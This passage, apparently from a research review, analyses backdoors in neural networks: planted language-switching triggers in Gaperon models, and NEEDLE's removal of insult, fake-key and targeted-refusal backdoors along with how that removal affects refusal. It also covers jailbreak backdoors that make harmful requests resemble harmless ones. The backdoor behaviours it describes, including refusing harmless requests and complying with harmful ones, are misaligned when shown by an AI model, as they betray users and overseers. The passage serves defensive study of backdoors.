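So one direction isn't enough for four triggers, but ten are nearly enough. The table has no entries between 1 and 10, so the number needed could be as low as two. Across all the networks, attack success fell from between 94 and 99.8 per cent to an average of 2.07 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 1.24 points on average. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so even if it took the whole average loss and no other class gained, its own accuracy would fall by only about 12 points. The filter therefore can't generally be working by erasing that class. The ResNet-18 in the table has a clean accuracy of 94 per cent on validation images,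 while the same configuration reaches 98 per cent on test images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the 18 directions don't belong to the backdoor. Step 2 subtracts the average clean image rather than the same image without its trigger, so the result for a triggered horse also includes whatever distinguishes horses from the average. In the three-feature network, the clean average is (2, 2.33, 1), and subtracting it from the triggered horse leaves (2, −0.33, 2). About half of that vector's squared length comes from the horse feature, which the trigger doesn't affect. This probably inflates the number of directions and may explain why filtering 100 of them ruins clean accuracy.

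The method also assumes that the defender already has samples carrying the attack's triggers, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a near-oracle assumption. To see how much this matters, they fitted the filter on four of the eight trigger types and tested it on the other four. Attack success was 2.14 per cent on the held-out types and 0.85 per cent on the types used for fitting. This is the best evidence in their study that different triggers share directions. But at test time the "clean-label" trigger is the same corner patch as another of the eight, and they don't say how they divided the types, so the filter may already have been fitted on one of the held-out triggers.

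Yu got much worse results from a similar idea. He used networks with one trigger each, computed the shifts from pairs of the same image with and without it, and tried deleting between 1 and 256 directions from the features just before the output layer. A single direction gave the best balance between attack success and clean accuracy, and most of the backdoors survived its removal. The label changes only if the deletion closes the target's lead, that is, if

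lead of target < fall in target score + rise in best other score.

| Trigger | Attack success after deletion | Average of left side minus right side |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14% | −0.67 |
| Image warp | 68% | 0.11 |
| Blended | 89% | 0.44 |
| Wave pattern | 94% | 0.75 |

One possible reason is that the trigger has replaced the image's own features by this late layer, rather than just outweighing them, so a small remainder of the shift is enough to keep the label after the deletion.

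That doesn't explain why Chatterjee and colleagues' filter stopped the same kinds of trigger. They applied it one step earlier, before the network averages its activations over image positions, and their networks had learned several triggers at once. Nobody has tested these differences separately. They also didn't try the filter on patterns like Abad and colleagues', which would show whether removing the shared directions blocks other routes to the target class or only the routes that the planted triggers use.

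## A language-switching trigger inside an 8-billion-parameter model

Just before the output, a backdoor direction has to overlap with the direction that raises the target's score, so earlier layers are a better place to look for a separate subspace. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, traced one trigger's signal through every layer of a language model.

Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion weights, is the middle-sized of three French-English models that Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaperon*. They planted a harmless backdoor in all three so that others could study it. A phrase of three Latin words makes the models continue English text in French, and another phrase makes them switch to German. For each phrase, the training data contained 25,600 poisoned samples, in which English text leads up to the phrase and continues in the other language after it. Each sample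 appeared once among trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time in Gaperon-8B.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the nine-token French trigger. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer's attention and MLP add their outputs to that vector. Attention can bring in information only from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. In these experiments the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, so the last position is that of the trigger's ninth token.

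### Activation patching and linear probes

Activation patching tests which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English prompt that ends with the trigger, and store the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens, so that the output returns to English.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation in one place, such as a single attention head.

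If the output moves back towards French, the restored activation carries information that the switch depends on. Kulumba and colleagues measure this with the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. The median difference is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. The recovery is

(patched − noisy) / (triggered − noisy),

so a component that raises the difference to 3.1 has a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62 per cent. Recoveries for different components need not add up to 100 per cent, because an early component has its effect through later ones. The reverse test puts a noisy activation into the triggered run and measures how much of the switch disappears.

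A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Each probe here computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and turns it into a probability that the text is French. Kulumba and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 30 English sentences and their French translations. A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but it takes patching to show whether the model uses it.

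### From Latin to French

The signal reaches the last position in layers 3 to 7. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy information between positions in parallel, and many of them carry part of the signal. No single head has a recovery above about 3 per cent, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 per cent.

The order of the tokens matters mainly within words. The trigger still works about 96 per cent of the time with its three words in four other orders, and 70 per cent of the time with them in reverse order. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12 per cent of prompts favoured French, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. They suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results, a sum that doesn't depend on word order.

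The timing of this stage depends partly on the method. Random noise sometimes made the model write code fragments or repeated characters instead of English, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. With these words, restoring the last position's vector at layer 3 recovered 47 per cent of the effect, compared with 1 per cent with noise. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods gave results within about three percentage points of each other.

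From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position. Corrupting that position's vector at any one of these layers removes about 95 per cent of the switch when English words replace the trigger, and more than 100 per cent with noise. This is expected at the last layer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. After corruption at layer 15, attention could in principle have copied the trigger's signal again from earlier positions, but the result shows that it mostly doesn't.

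Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle layers as carrying the signal without adding to it, but layer 17 is a possible exception. Recovery from its attention averages 22 per cent but varies a lot between prompts, and switching that attention off did not reliably stop the backdoor.

The MLP in layer 31 then turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Its recovery is about 62 per cent, nearly three times that of any other MLP or attention layer.

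### How strong is the evidence for a right angle?

The probes classify ordinary French text as French at every layer. For triggered text, the probability they assign to French is near zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rises to almost 1 at the last layer. Because the switch still depends on the last position throughout, Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal lies at a right angle to the direction that distinguishes natural French from English.

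An invented example with two numbers shows how this could work. The first number is negative for English and positive for French, and the second represents the trigger. The probe uses only the first number, while the last layer adds the first to twice the second.

| Text | Running vector | Probe's probability of French | Final French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (−3, 0) | 5% | −3 |
| French | (3, 0) | 95% | 3 |
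| English with trigger, shift at a right angle | (−3, 4) | 5% | 5 |
| English with trigger, shift at 63 degrees | (−1, 4) | 27% | 7 |

In the third row, the probe misses a signal that decides the output. But it also classifies the last row as English, even though that shift moves the text noticeably towards French. A probe classifies a vector by where it ends up, so the classification can't establish the angle of the shift.

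To measure the geometry more directly, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the English vector from the French one for each of the 30 sentence pairs and averaged the differences to get a natural language direction. They used the average cosine similarity between the 30 differences to check how well they agreed. The agreement was good only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes have the most trouble finding the signal, the natural language direction is poorly defined, and they acknowledge that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They therefore rely mainly on the patching results. These are good evidence that the signal passes through the last position, but corrupting a whole vector can't show which direction within it matters, and it can also make the output nonsensical.

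The probes may also have failed simply because they detect the language of the text so far. The prompt is in English until the Latin phrase, so classifying it as English may be correct. The model could have a separate representation of the language it is about to write, with or without a backdoor. An English request for a French translation would test this, because it also leads from English text to French output. If the probes classified that request as English too, we could conclude little about backdoors from their failure. Kulumba and colleagues did not include such prompts.

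Another reason for caution is that a network without a backdoor can also use a signal that probes miss. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count shapes. In its middle layers, copying one shape's vector from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely decode the count from such vectors. In the last layers, probes decoded the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer changed the answer.

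### Components shared with natural French and German

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads that process the triggers with those that process natural language. It came out three months before the study by Kulumba and colleagues, from an overlapping group of researchers, and seems to reach the opposite conclusion.

To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct first token in the target language. To find the language heads, they used no trigger and patched from prompts with a French or German context into prompts with an English one. They then compared the top ten heads in each list using the Jaccard index,

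number of heads in both lists / number of heads in at least one.

For Gaperon-8B, the index was 0.33 for French (five of ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six of ten). Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the backdoor did not create these heads.

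The two studies are compatible because they mostly describe different layers. The strongest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly fail to detect the signal. The trigger can therefore have a separate representation in the middle of the network and still use ordinary language components near the output. There is also some overlap in the earliest layers, where the probes give even shuffled trigger tokens about a 50 per cent chance of being French, but this comes from the Latin tokens themselves and disappears by layer 4.

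The invented example shows how a shared component can use a separate signal. The last layer in the example produces French from either the first number or the second, so the two signals can be at right angles when they reach that layer and still have the same effect.

Sharing a head also doesn't imply sharing a direction, since one head can write in many directions. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head under the French trigger with its average output in natural French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity was 0.37, which is well above chance, but only about 14 per cent of either output's squared length lies along the other. The evidence that the trigger uses existing components is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the same representations.

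Removing the shared heads made the model noticeably worse at predicting German text, both with the trigger and in a natural German context. Removing them had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French. So for the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, the shared heads contribute to the switch but don't seem necessary for it.

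### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Corrupting the whole vector at the last position stops the backdoor but can damage everything else the model does there. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector h as

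h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the feature directions, and the z's say how active each feature is. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the z's at zero for any given input. For Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues used 32,768 or 131,072 features. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property of the text, but the set isn't unique. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

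Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on three kinds of activations: the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the running vector itself. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on requests for a translation, and scored them with F1. They then tested up to ten of the best candidates in two ways. Ablation sets the features to zero on triggered prompts, and steering adds one feature's direction to English prompts without the trigger. These are the best results at layer 15 from four autoencoders for each kind of activation, with extra triggered examples in the autoencoders' training data:

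| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Running vector | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Running vector | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

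All three kinds of activations contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only features of the running vector control the output. This makes sense because by layer 15 the running vector already holds the signal that earlier heads put there. Deleting a feature from the running vector can remove what has built up so far, while deleting one from a single layer's attention output removes only what that layer would have added.

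The German results also show that stopping a behaviour can be easier than starting it. Ablation eliminated the switch in the best case, while steering never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so steering along one direction may not be enough to make the model write it.

*Decodability is Not Causality (2026)* reports the same distinction outside backdoors, in a study of true and deceptive answers. Many of the features a probe relied on reflected the behaviour without causing it.

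Ablation replaces the running vector with the autoencoder's approximation, and a poor approximation can stop the backdoor by itself. This happened at layer 15 with two of the four autoencoders for the running vector, so Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages at least half the time with the approximation alone. In the best French case, the model switched on 82 per cent of prompts before ablation and 3 per cent after it.

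They also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, which gives some indirect evidence about a separate subspace. At layer 15, using the approximations from the autoencoders with the strongest steering reduced triggered switching to 16 per cent for French and zero for German. That would be expected if the signal lay in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, since the autoencoders would not have learned to preserve them. But general inaccuracy would explain the result equally well, since some autoencoders trained on text with the trigger failed in the same way.

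At layer 26, the best trigger-free approximations preserved the language switch on 75 per cent of prompts for French and 92 per cent for German. Ablating selected features reduced both figures to 39 per cent. Features learned from ordinary text can therefore represent much of the signal by that layer, although the French probes still largely fail to detect it. This is evidence against a backdoor subspace that natural features don't use at all, at least in the later layers.

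By layer 31 the signal looks mostly like ordinary French. The best French feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activations in the comparison came from triggered prompts. Ablating the candidate features didn't reduce language switching, and steering with them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. These features seem to reflect an output language that is already set.

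### Hidden from one probe

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that a defence that looks for language-like activations in the middle layers would miss this trigger. Their conclusion does not rule out other defences. Antoun and colleagues' features identify triggered prompts almost perfectly at layer 15 of the same model, though they needed known triggered prompts to select these features.

A probe's failure to detect information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from such a failure among the inappropriate uses of probes. Each probe here learned from only 60 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions can separate the two languages perfectly. Training finds one of them, and another might respond differently to the trigger.

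Some probes can find a backdoor without any examples of its trigger. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors that made them write insecure code or insult the user. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the average difference in activations between the two as the probe's direction. A random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time, probably because the trigger changed those models' activations so strongly that many different directions could detect it. It is unclear whether the same kind of probe would work on Gaperon, since switching to French isn't dangerous and may have nothing to do with the difference between "yes" and "no".

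The results from Gaperon cover one family of models and one kind of behaviour. Members of one Inria team helped build the models and carried out all three studies of the triggers. The detailed path comes only from the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, because the German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret and the autoencoders for the largest model did not train reliably. Switching to French relies on an ability that the model uses all the time, whereas a harmful backdoor may rely on one that safety training normally suppresses. The researchers also knew the trigger in every experiment. A defender who doesn't know it could train the same autoencoders, but would have no triggered prompts to help pick out the relevant features from tens of thousands of others.

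## Backdoor removal in chat models and the overlap with refusal

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can find directions in the running vector that control refusal. Refusal is therefore a good test of whether backdoors have their own separate directions. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson deleted a backdoor direction from each of two chat models and found that both then gave more harmful answers. Their method, NEEDLE, deletes the backdoor direction but protects four directions that refusal uses. It assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

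### The planted behaviours

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, two chat models with about 4 billion weights each, to show one of three behaviours when the trigger is present:

- Sentiment steering: the model answers any request with "You are stupid!"
- Targeted refusal: the model declines a harmless request with a fixed apology.
- Code injection: the model writes a fake secret key into its code, but only if the triggered prompt asks for code.

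They planted each behaviour with two triggers, a made-up word inserted in the prompt and an opening sentence that gives the current year. This produced six backdoored versions of each model. Before removal, every trigger worked at least 97.5 per cent of the time.

### Deleting one direction and keeping four

To find the backdoor direction, the researchers let the model answer 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer they average the running vector over the tokens of the answers, which gives a triggered mean μ_t and an ordinary mean μ_o. They then compute

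δ = μ_t − μ_o

b̃ = δ − (μ_o · δ / |μ_o|²) μ_o

b = b̃ / |b̃|.

The second line removes the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary mean, so deleting b leaves that mean unchanged. For example, suppose the ordinary mean is (4, 0, 0) and the triggered mean is (5, 3, 4). The difference is (1, 3, 4). Removing its part along the ordinary mean leaves (0, 3, 4), and scaling that to unit length gives b = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

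The refusal directions come from 100 pairs of answers to harmful requests, each pair containing one refusal and one compliant answer. One direction is the average difference between the two answers, after a similar correction. Singular value decomposition gives three more, which are the directions in which the pairs' differences vary most around that average.

If R is the matrix with the four refusal directions as its columns, the edit is

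u = b − R Rᵀ b

W_new = W − u (bᵀ W) / |u|².

Here u is the part of b outside the refusal subspace. The new matrix writes nothing along b, and what it writes along the refusal directions is the same as before. Plain removal is the weight orthogonalisation that Karayalçin and colleagues used on vision transformers, with b in place of u. In the invented model, let refusal have the single direction (0, 1, 0):

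| Vector | Before | Plain removal | Refusal protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Answer with trigger | (5, 3, 4) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 3, −2.25) |
| Refusal of a harmful request | (4, 5, 0) | (4, 3.2, −2.4) | (4, 5, −3.75) |

Plain removal weakens the refusal from 5 to 3.2, while the protected edit keeps it at 5. But the protected edit also leaves the triggered answer's refusal component at 3. It reduces the projection onto b to zero by making the third number negative.

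The protected edit changes each output more than plain removal does, by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between b and the refusal subspace. The factor is 1.25 at c = 0.6 and about 2 at c = 0.86. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, no edit could in general remove the output's component along b and leave its component in the refusal subspace unchanged.

Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Because each edit changes the inputs to later layers, they also fit a small correction at every layer that restores the original refusal components without adding anything along b.

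### What happens to refusal

To measure safety, the researchers gave the models 749 harmful requests and used a classifier to find the harmful answers. For the change in ordinary outputs they used the KL divergence,

Σ p(v) log( p(v) / p′(v) ),

where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities of the next token v before and after the edit. It is zero if nothing changes. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, a change to 60 and 40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a change to 90 and 10 gives 0.51.

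The table shows the results for sentiment steering on Gemma, with the made-up word as the trigger. Two of the comparison methods fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts and answers, one without the trigger and the other with it added to each prompt. CROW fine-tunes the model while encouraging consecutive layers to have similar activations. BD-VAX trains additional clean and backdoored copies of the model, compares them to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model.

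| Treatment | Attack success | Harmful answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 47.5% | – |
| Plain removal | 5.5% | 61.5% | 0.04 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2% | 59.1% | 0.04 |
| Four protected, no correction | 2% | 54.2% | 0.04 |
| Four protected, with correction (NEEDLE) | 3% | 53.4% | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuning without the trigger | 22.5% | 38.9% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 0% | 47.9% | 0.65 |
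| CROW | 1.5% | 51.4% | 0.97 |
| BD-VAX | 15% | 42.7% | 0.91 |

Plain backdoor removal raises the harmful-answer rate by 14 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduces that increase by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance given 749 requests, while NEEDLE reduces it by about 8. On Qwen, the rate rises by 12.8 points with plain removal and by 4.0 with NEEDLE.

The starting rate of harmful answers, 47.5 per cent, is very high, probably because the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had weakened refusal. The versions of Gemma trained for targeted refusal, whose data included safe refusals of harmful requests, gave harmful answers only 4 to 7 per cent of the time. The table therefore shows how much removing the backdoor further weakens refusal in a model that was already unsafe.

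Fine-tuning with the trigger did better than NEEDLE here on both attack success and harmful answers, though it changed ordinary outputs far more. It failed on code injection, which still worked 84 to 92 per cent of the time, whereas NEEDLE reduced code injection to zero on both models.

Averaged over all six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the attack success rate to 1.7 per cent on Gemma and 5 per cent on Qwen. The lowest averages among the other methods were 5 per cent for CROW on Gemma and 28 per cent for BD-VAX on Qwen, but CROW also raised the rate of harmful answers on Gemma by 20 points. On Qwen, NEEDLE lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 points on average, but only because of one backdoor, for which the rate fell from 57 to 28 per cent. Over the other five, it rose by 1.2 points on average.

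NEEDLE also reduced attack success from 100 to 0.5 per cent on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and it worked on two models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning all the weights instead of a small add-on. These results support the claim that a backdoor depends on few directions, although NEEDLE estimates a new direction at each of its 23 layers.

Attack success rate can overstate how well a backdoor has been removed, because it counts only answers recognised as the planted one. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a slightly reworded answer can therefore count as a cure, and describes a method that looked 95 per cent effective by this measure but may have been only 46 per cent effective. Kim and colleagues check for a list of phrases that would catch most rewordings of the apology, but a different insult or secret key could be missed.

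### How large the overlap is

The cosine between b and the refusal subspace is the length of b's projection onto it, |Rᵀ b|. A random direction has on average a share k/d of its squared length in a k-dimensional subspace, so the chance level of 1/√d for a single direction becomes

√(k/d).

The running vectors of both models have 2,560 numbers, so the cosine expected by chance is about 0.02 for one refusal direction and 0.04 for four. The cosines below are averages over the edited layers, and the trigger is again the made-up word.

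| Behaviour and model | Cosine, one direction | Cosine, four directions | Attack success after NEEDLE | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection, Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0% | +0.9 points |
| Code injection, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0% | −0.1 points |
| Sentiment steering, Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 | 3% | +5.8 points |
| Sentiment steering, Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 | 2% | +4.0 points |
| Targeted refusal, Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0% | +9.1 points |
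| Targeted refusal, Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 11.5% | +2.5 points |

For sentiment steering on Qwen, a cosine of 0.59 means that about 35 per cent of the backdoor direction's squared length lies in four dimensions out of 2,560. This is strong evidence against a backdoor subspace that natural features don't use. Kulumba and colleagues concluded that their French trigger is separate from the directions a model uses to identify languages, but the sentiment-steering backdoor clearly overlaps with the refusal directions.

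The overlap is largest for targeted refusal, as expected, since the planted behaviour is itself a refusal. The Qwen figure is uncertain because the paper gives 0.86 in one place and 0.73 in another. Where the overlap is large, removal leads to more harmful answers on Gemma and leaves part of the backdoor in place on Qwen. In the invented model, protecting refusal also protects the part of the shift that looks like refusal, which might explain why the backdoor survives.

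The code injection backdoor comes closest to having a separate direction. About 3 to 4 per cent of the direction's squared length still lies in the refusal subspace, roughly 20 times the share expected by chance, but removing the direction hardly affected refusal or scores on coding tests. However, this comparison covers only refusal, and a code backdoor seems more likely to share directions the model uses for code. The words that the code injection direction makes more likely include "KEY" and "SECRET", and those for sentiment steering include "stupid". Fragments of the trigger also appeared. Each direction therefore represents both the trigger and the planted answer, and the model could presumably represent insults and keys before anyone planted a backdoor.

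Part of this comes from how the researchers estimate b. With sentiment steering, the triggered answers are insults and the untriggered ones are real answers, so the average difference includes everything that distinguishes insults from real answers. Insults, like refusals, don't help the user, which may be why the insult direction overlaps with refusal. For targeted refusal, the researchers instead fed the model the same answer after the prompt with and without the trigger, which better isolates the trigger's effect.

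### Are four refusal directions enough, and is chance the right baseline?

The overlap would mean little if the three additional directions were unrelated to refusal, so Kim and colleagues tested them on harmful requests that the models had refused. On Gemma, deleting the main refusal direction at one middle layer lowered the refusal rate from 95 to 48 per cent. Deleting only the additional three lowered it to 27 per cent, and deleting all four lowered it to 18 per cent. Random deletions of the same size as the four-direction deletion left it between 56 and 81 per cent. The order was the same on Qwen, but the effects were smaller. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses more than one refusal direction, computing a separate one for each set of test prompts.

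The √(k/d) baseline is lenient because directions that matter to a model are not random. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors can overlap with the refusal direction even in models without a backdoor. They steered six chat models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy, and measured the success rate of simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal). Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the vector pointed away from the refusal direction and less often when it pointed towards it. In five of the six models, the correlation between a vector's cosine with refusal and its effect on jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relation.

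So overlap with refusal isn't unique to backdoors, and a better baseline for NEEDLE would be how much ordinary behaviours overlap with the same four directions. If a harmless instruction to be rude gave a cosine of 0.5, the cosines of 0.40 and 0.59 for sentiment steering would be unremarkable. They would still be evidence against a separate backdoor subspace, because a backdoor that overlaps with refusal as much as ordinary behaviours do is using ordinary directions.

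Li, Fastowski and colleagues also removed the refusal component from their steering vectors, much as NEEDLE removes it from b. This reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreaks by only 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model. They suggest that a single direction doesn't capture all of refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Either could also explain why some loss of safety remains after NEEDLE.

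### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

The backdoors in NEEDLE make a model insult, refuse or leak a key, while a jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) traced how such a trigger changes a prompt's representation in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by comparing activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

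In Llama's first layer, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both sets were far from the activations for harmless requests. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for harmful requests with the trigger had moved towards those for harmless requests. At layer 31, near the output, their average cosine similarity was higher with harmless requests than with harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

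A trigger can therefore move an input into a region of activation space that the model already uses. On this account, the trigger makes a dangerous question look like one the model would answer anyway, so the model doesn't need a special mechanism for answering dangerous questions. The similarity at layer 31 is weak evidence for this, because the model is about to comply with both kinds of request, and that alone should make their representations converge. The movement in the middle layers is more informative. However, the cosines are uncentred, and the comparison lacks harmful requests with a neutral phrase added, which would show how much of the movement any extra words cause.

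Li, Han and colleagues then looked for neurons whose activation on triggered harmful requests differed strongly from their average on requests without the trigger. They sharply reduced the weights of these neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the total. Across five models and four attacks, the planted triggers' average success rate fell from 65 to 2.5 per cent, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks. Activations for triggered harmful requests also moved away from those for harmless requests in the middle layers, and closer to those for other harmful requests in the last layers.

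A few neurons could be enough to detect the trigger and move the prompt's representation into a region that harmless requests also occupy. The neurons that detect the trigger might then be fairly separate from those used for ordinary tasks, even though the resulting representation is not separate. Pruning doesn't establish that the neurons are separate, because ordinary tasks may also use the pruned neurons without depending on them.

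### Directions shared by several backdoors

Other studies of language models also found that a few components or directions control a backdoor. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) identifies attention heads that process backdoor features and uses them to build a vector that turns the backdoor on or off. If each backdoor had its own subspace, though, a direction from one backdoor should have little effect on another.

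Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They computed the mean difference between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, then subtracted it in models with other backdoors. Attack success fell by 80 percentage points for a jailbreak backdoor and by 77 points for a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. It fell by at most 2 points for two backdoors that make the model misjudge the sentiment of a text.

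These results suggest that the overlap with refusal doesn't fully explain the effect. The jailbreak backdoor makes the model more likely to comply and the refusal backdoor makes it more likely to refuse, so subtracting a direction that represented only refusal should weaken one and strengthen the other. Subtracting this direction weakened both. The direction may contain something common to several triggers, or the steering may have disrupted the answers enough to stop either behaviour.

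Mahmoud and colleagues also decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained for each model family. They found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested them on other backdoors. Suppressing one of these features eliminated the refusal backdoor and reduced harmful advice by 81 points in a backdoor triggered by a country's name. The autoencoders were not made for these backdoors, so their features probably correspond to directions that ordinary text also activates. This agrees with the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured and extends it beyond refusal.

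Results from unlearning are also mixed. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied several models with eight backdoors each, training them to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the backdoor that switches to German also suppressed the one that switches to French, as did unlearning the backdoors that force upper or lower case. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors intact. Two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the unlearning of the other kinds.

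Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning carries over from one backdoor to another when the two removals change the model's components by similar amounts. Their measure captures the size of the change in each attention head and MLP but not its direction, so it can't show whether the backdoors share directions as well as components.
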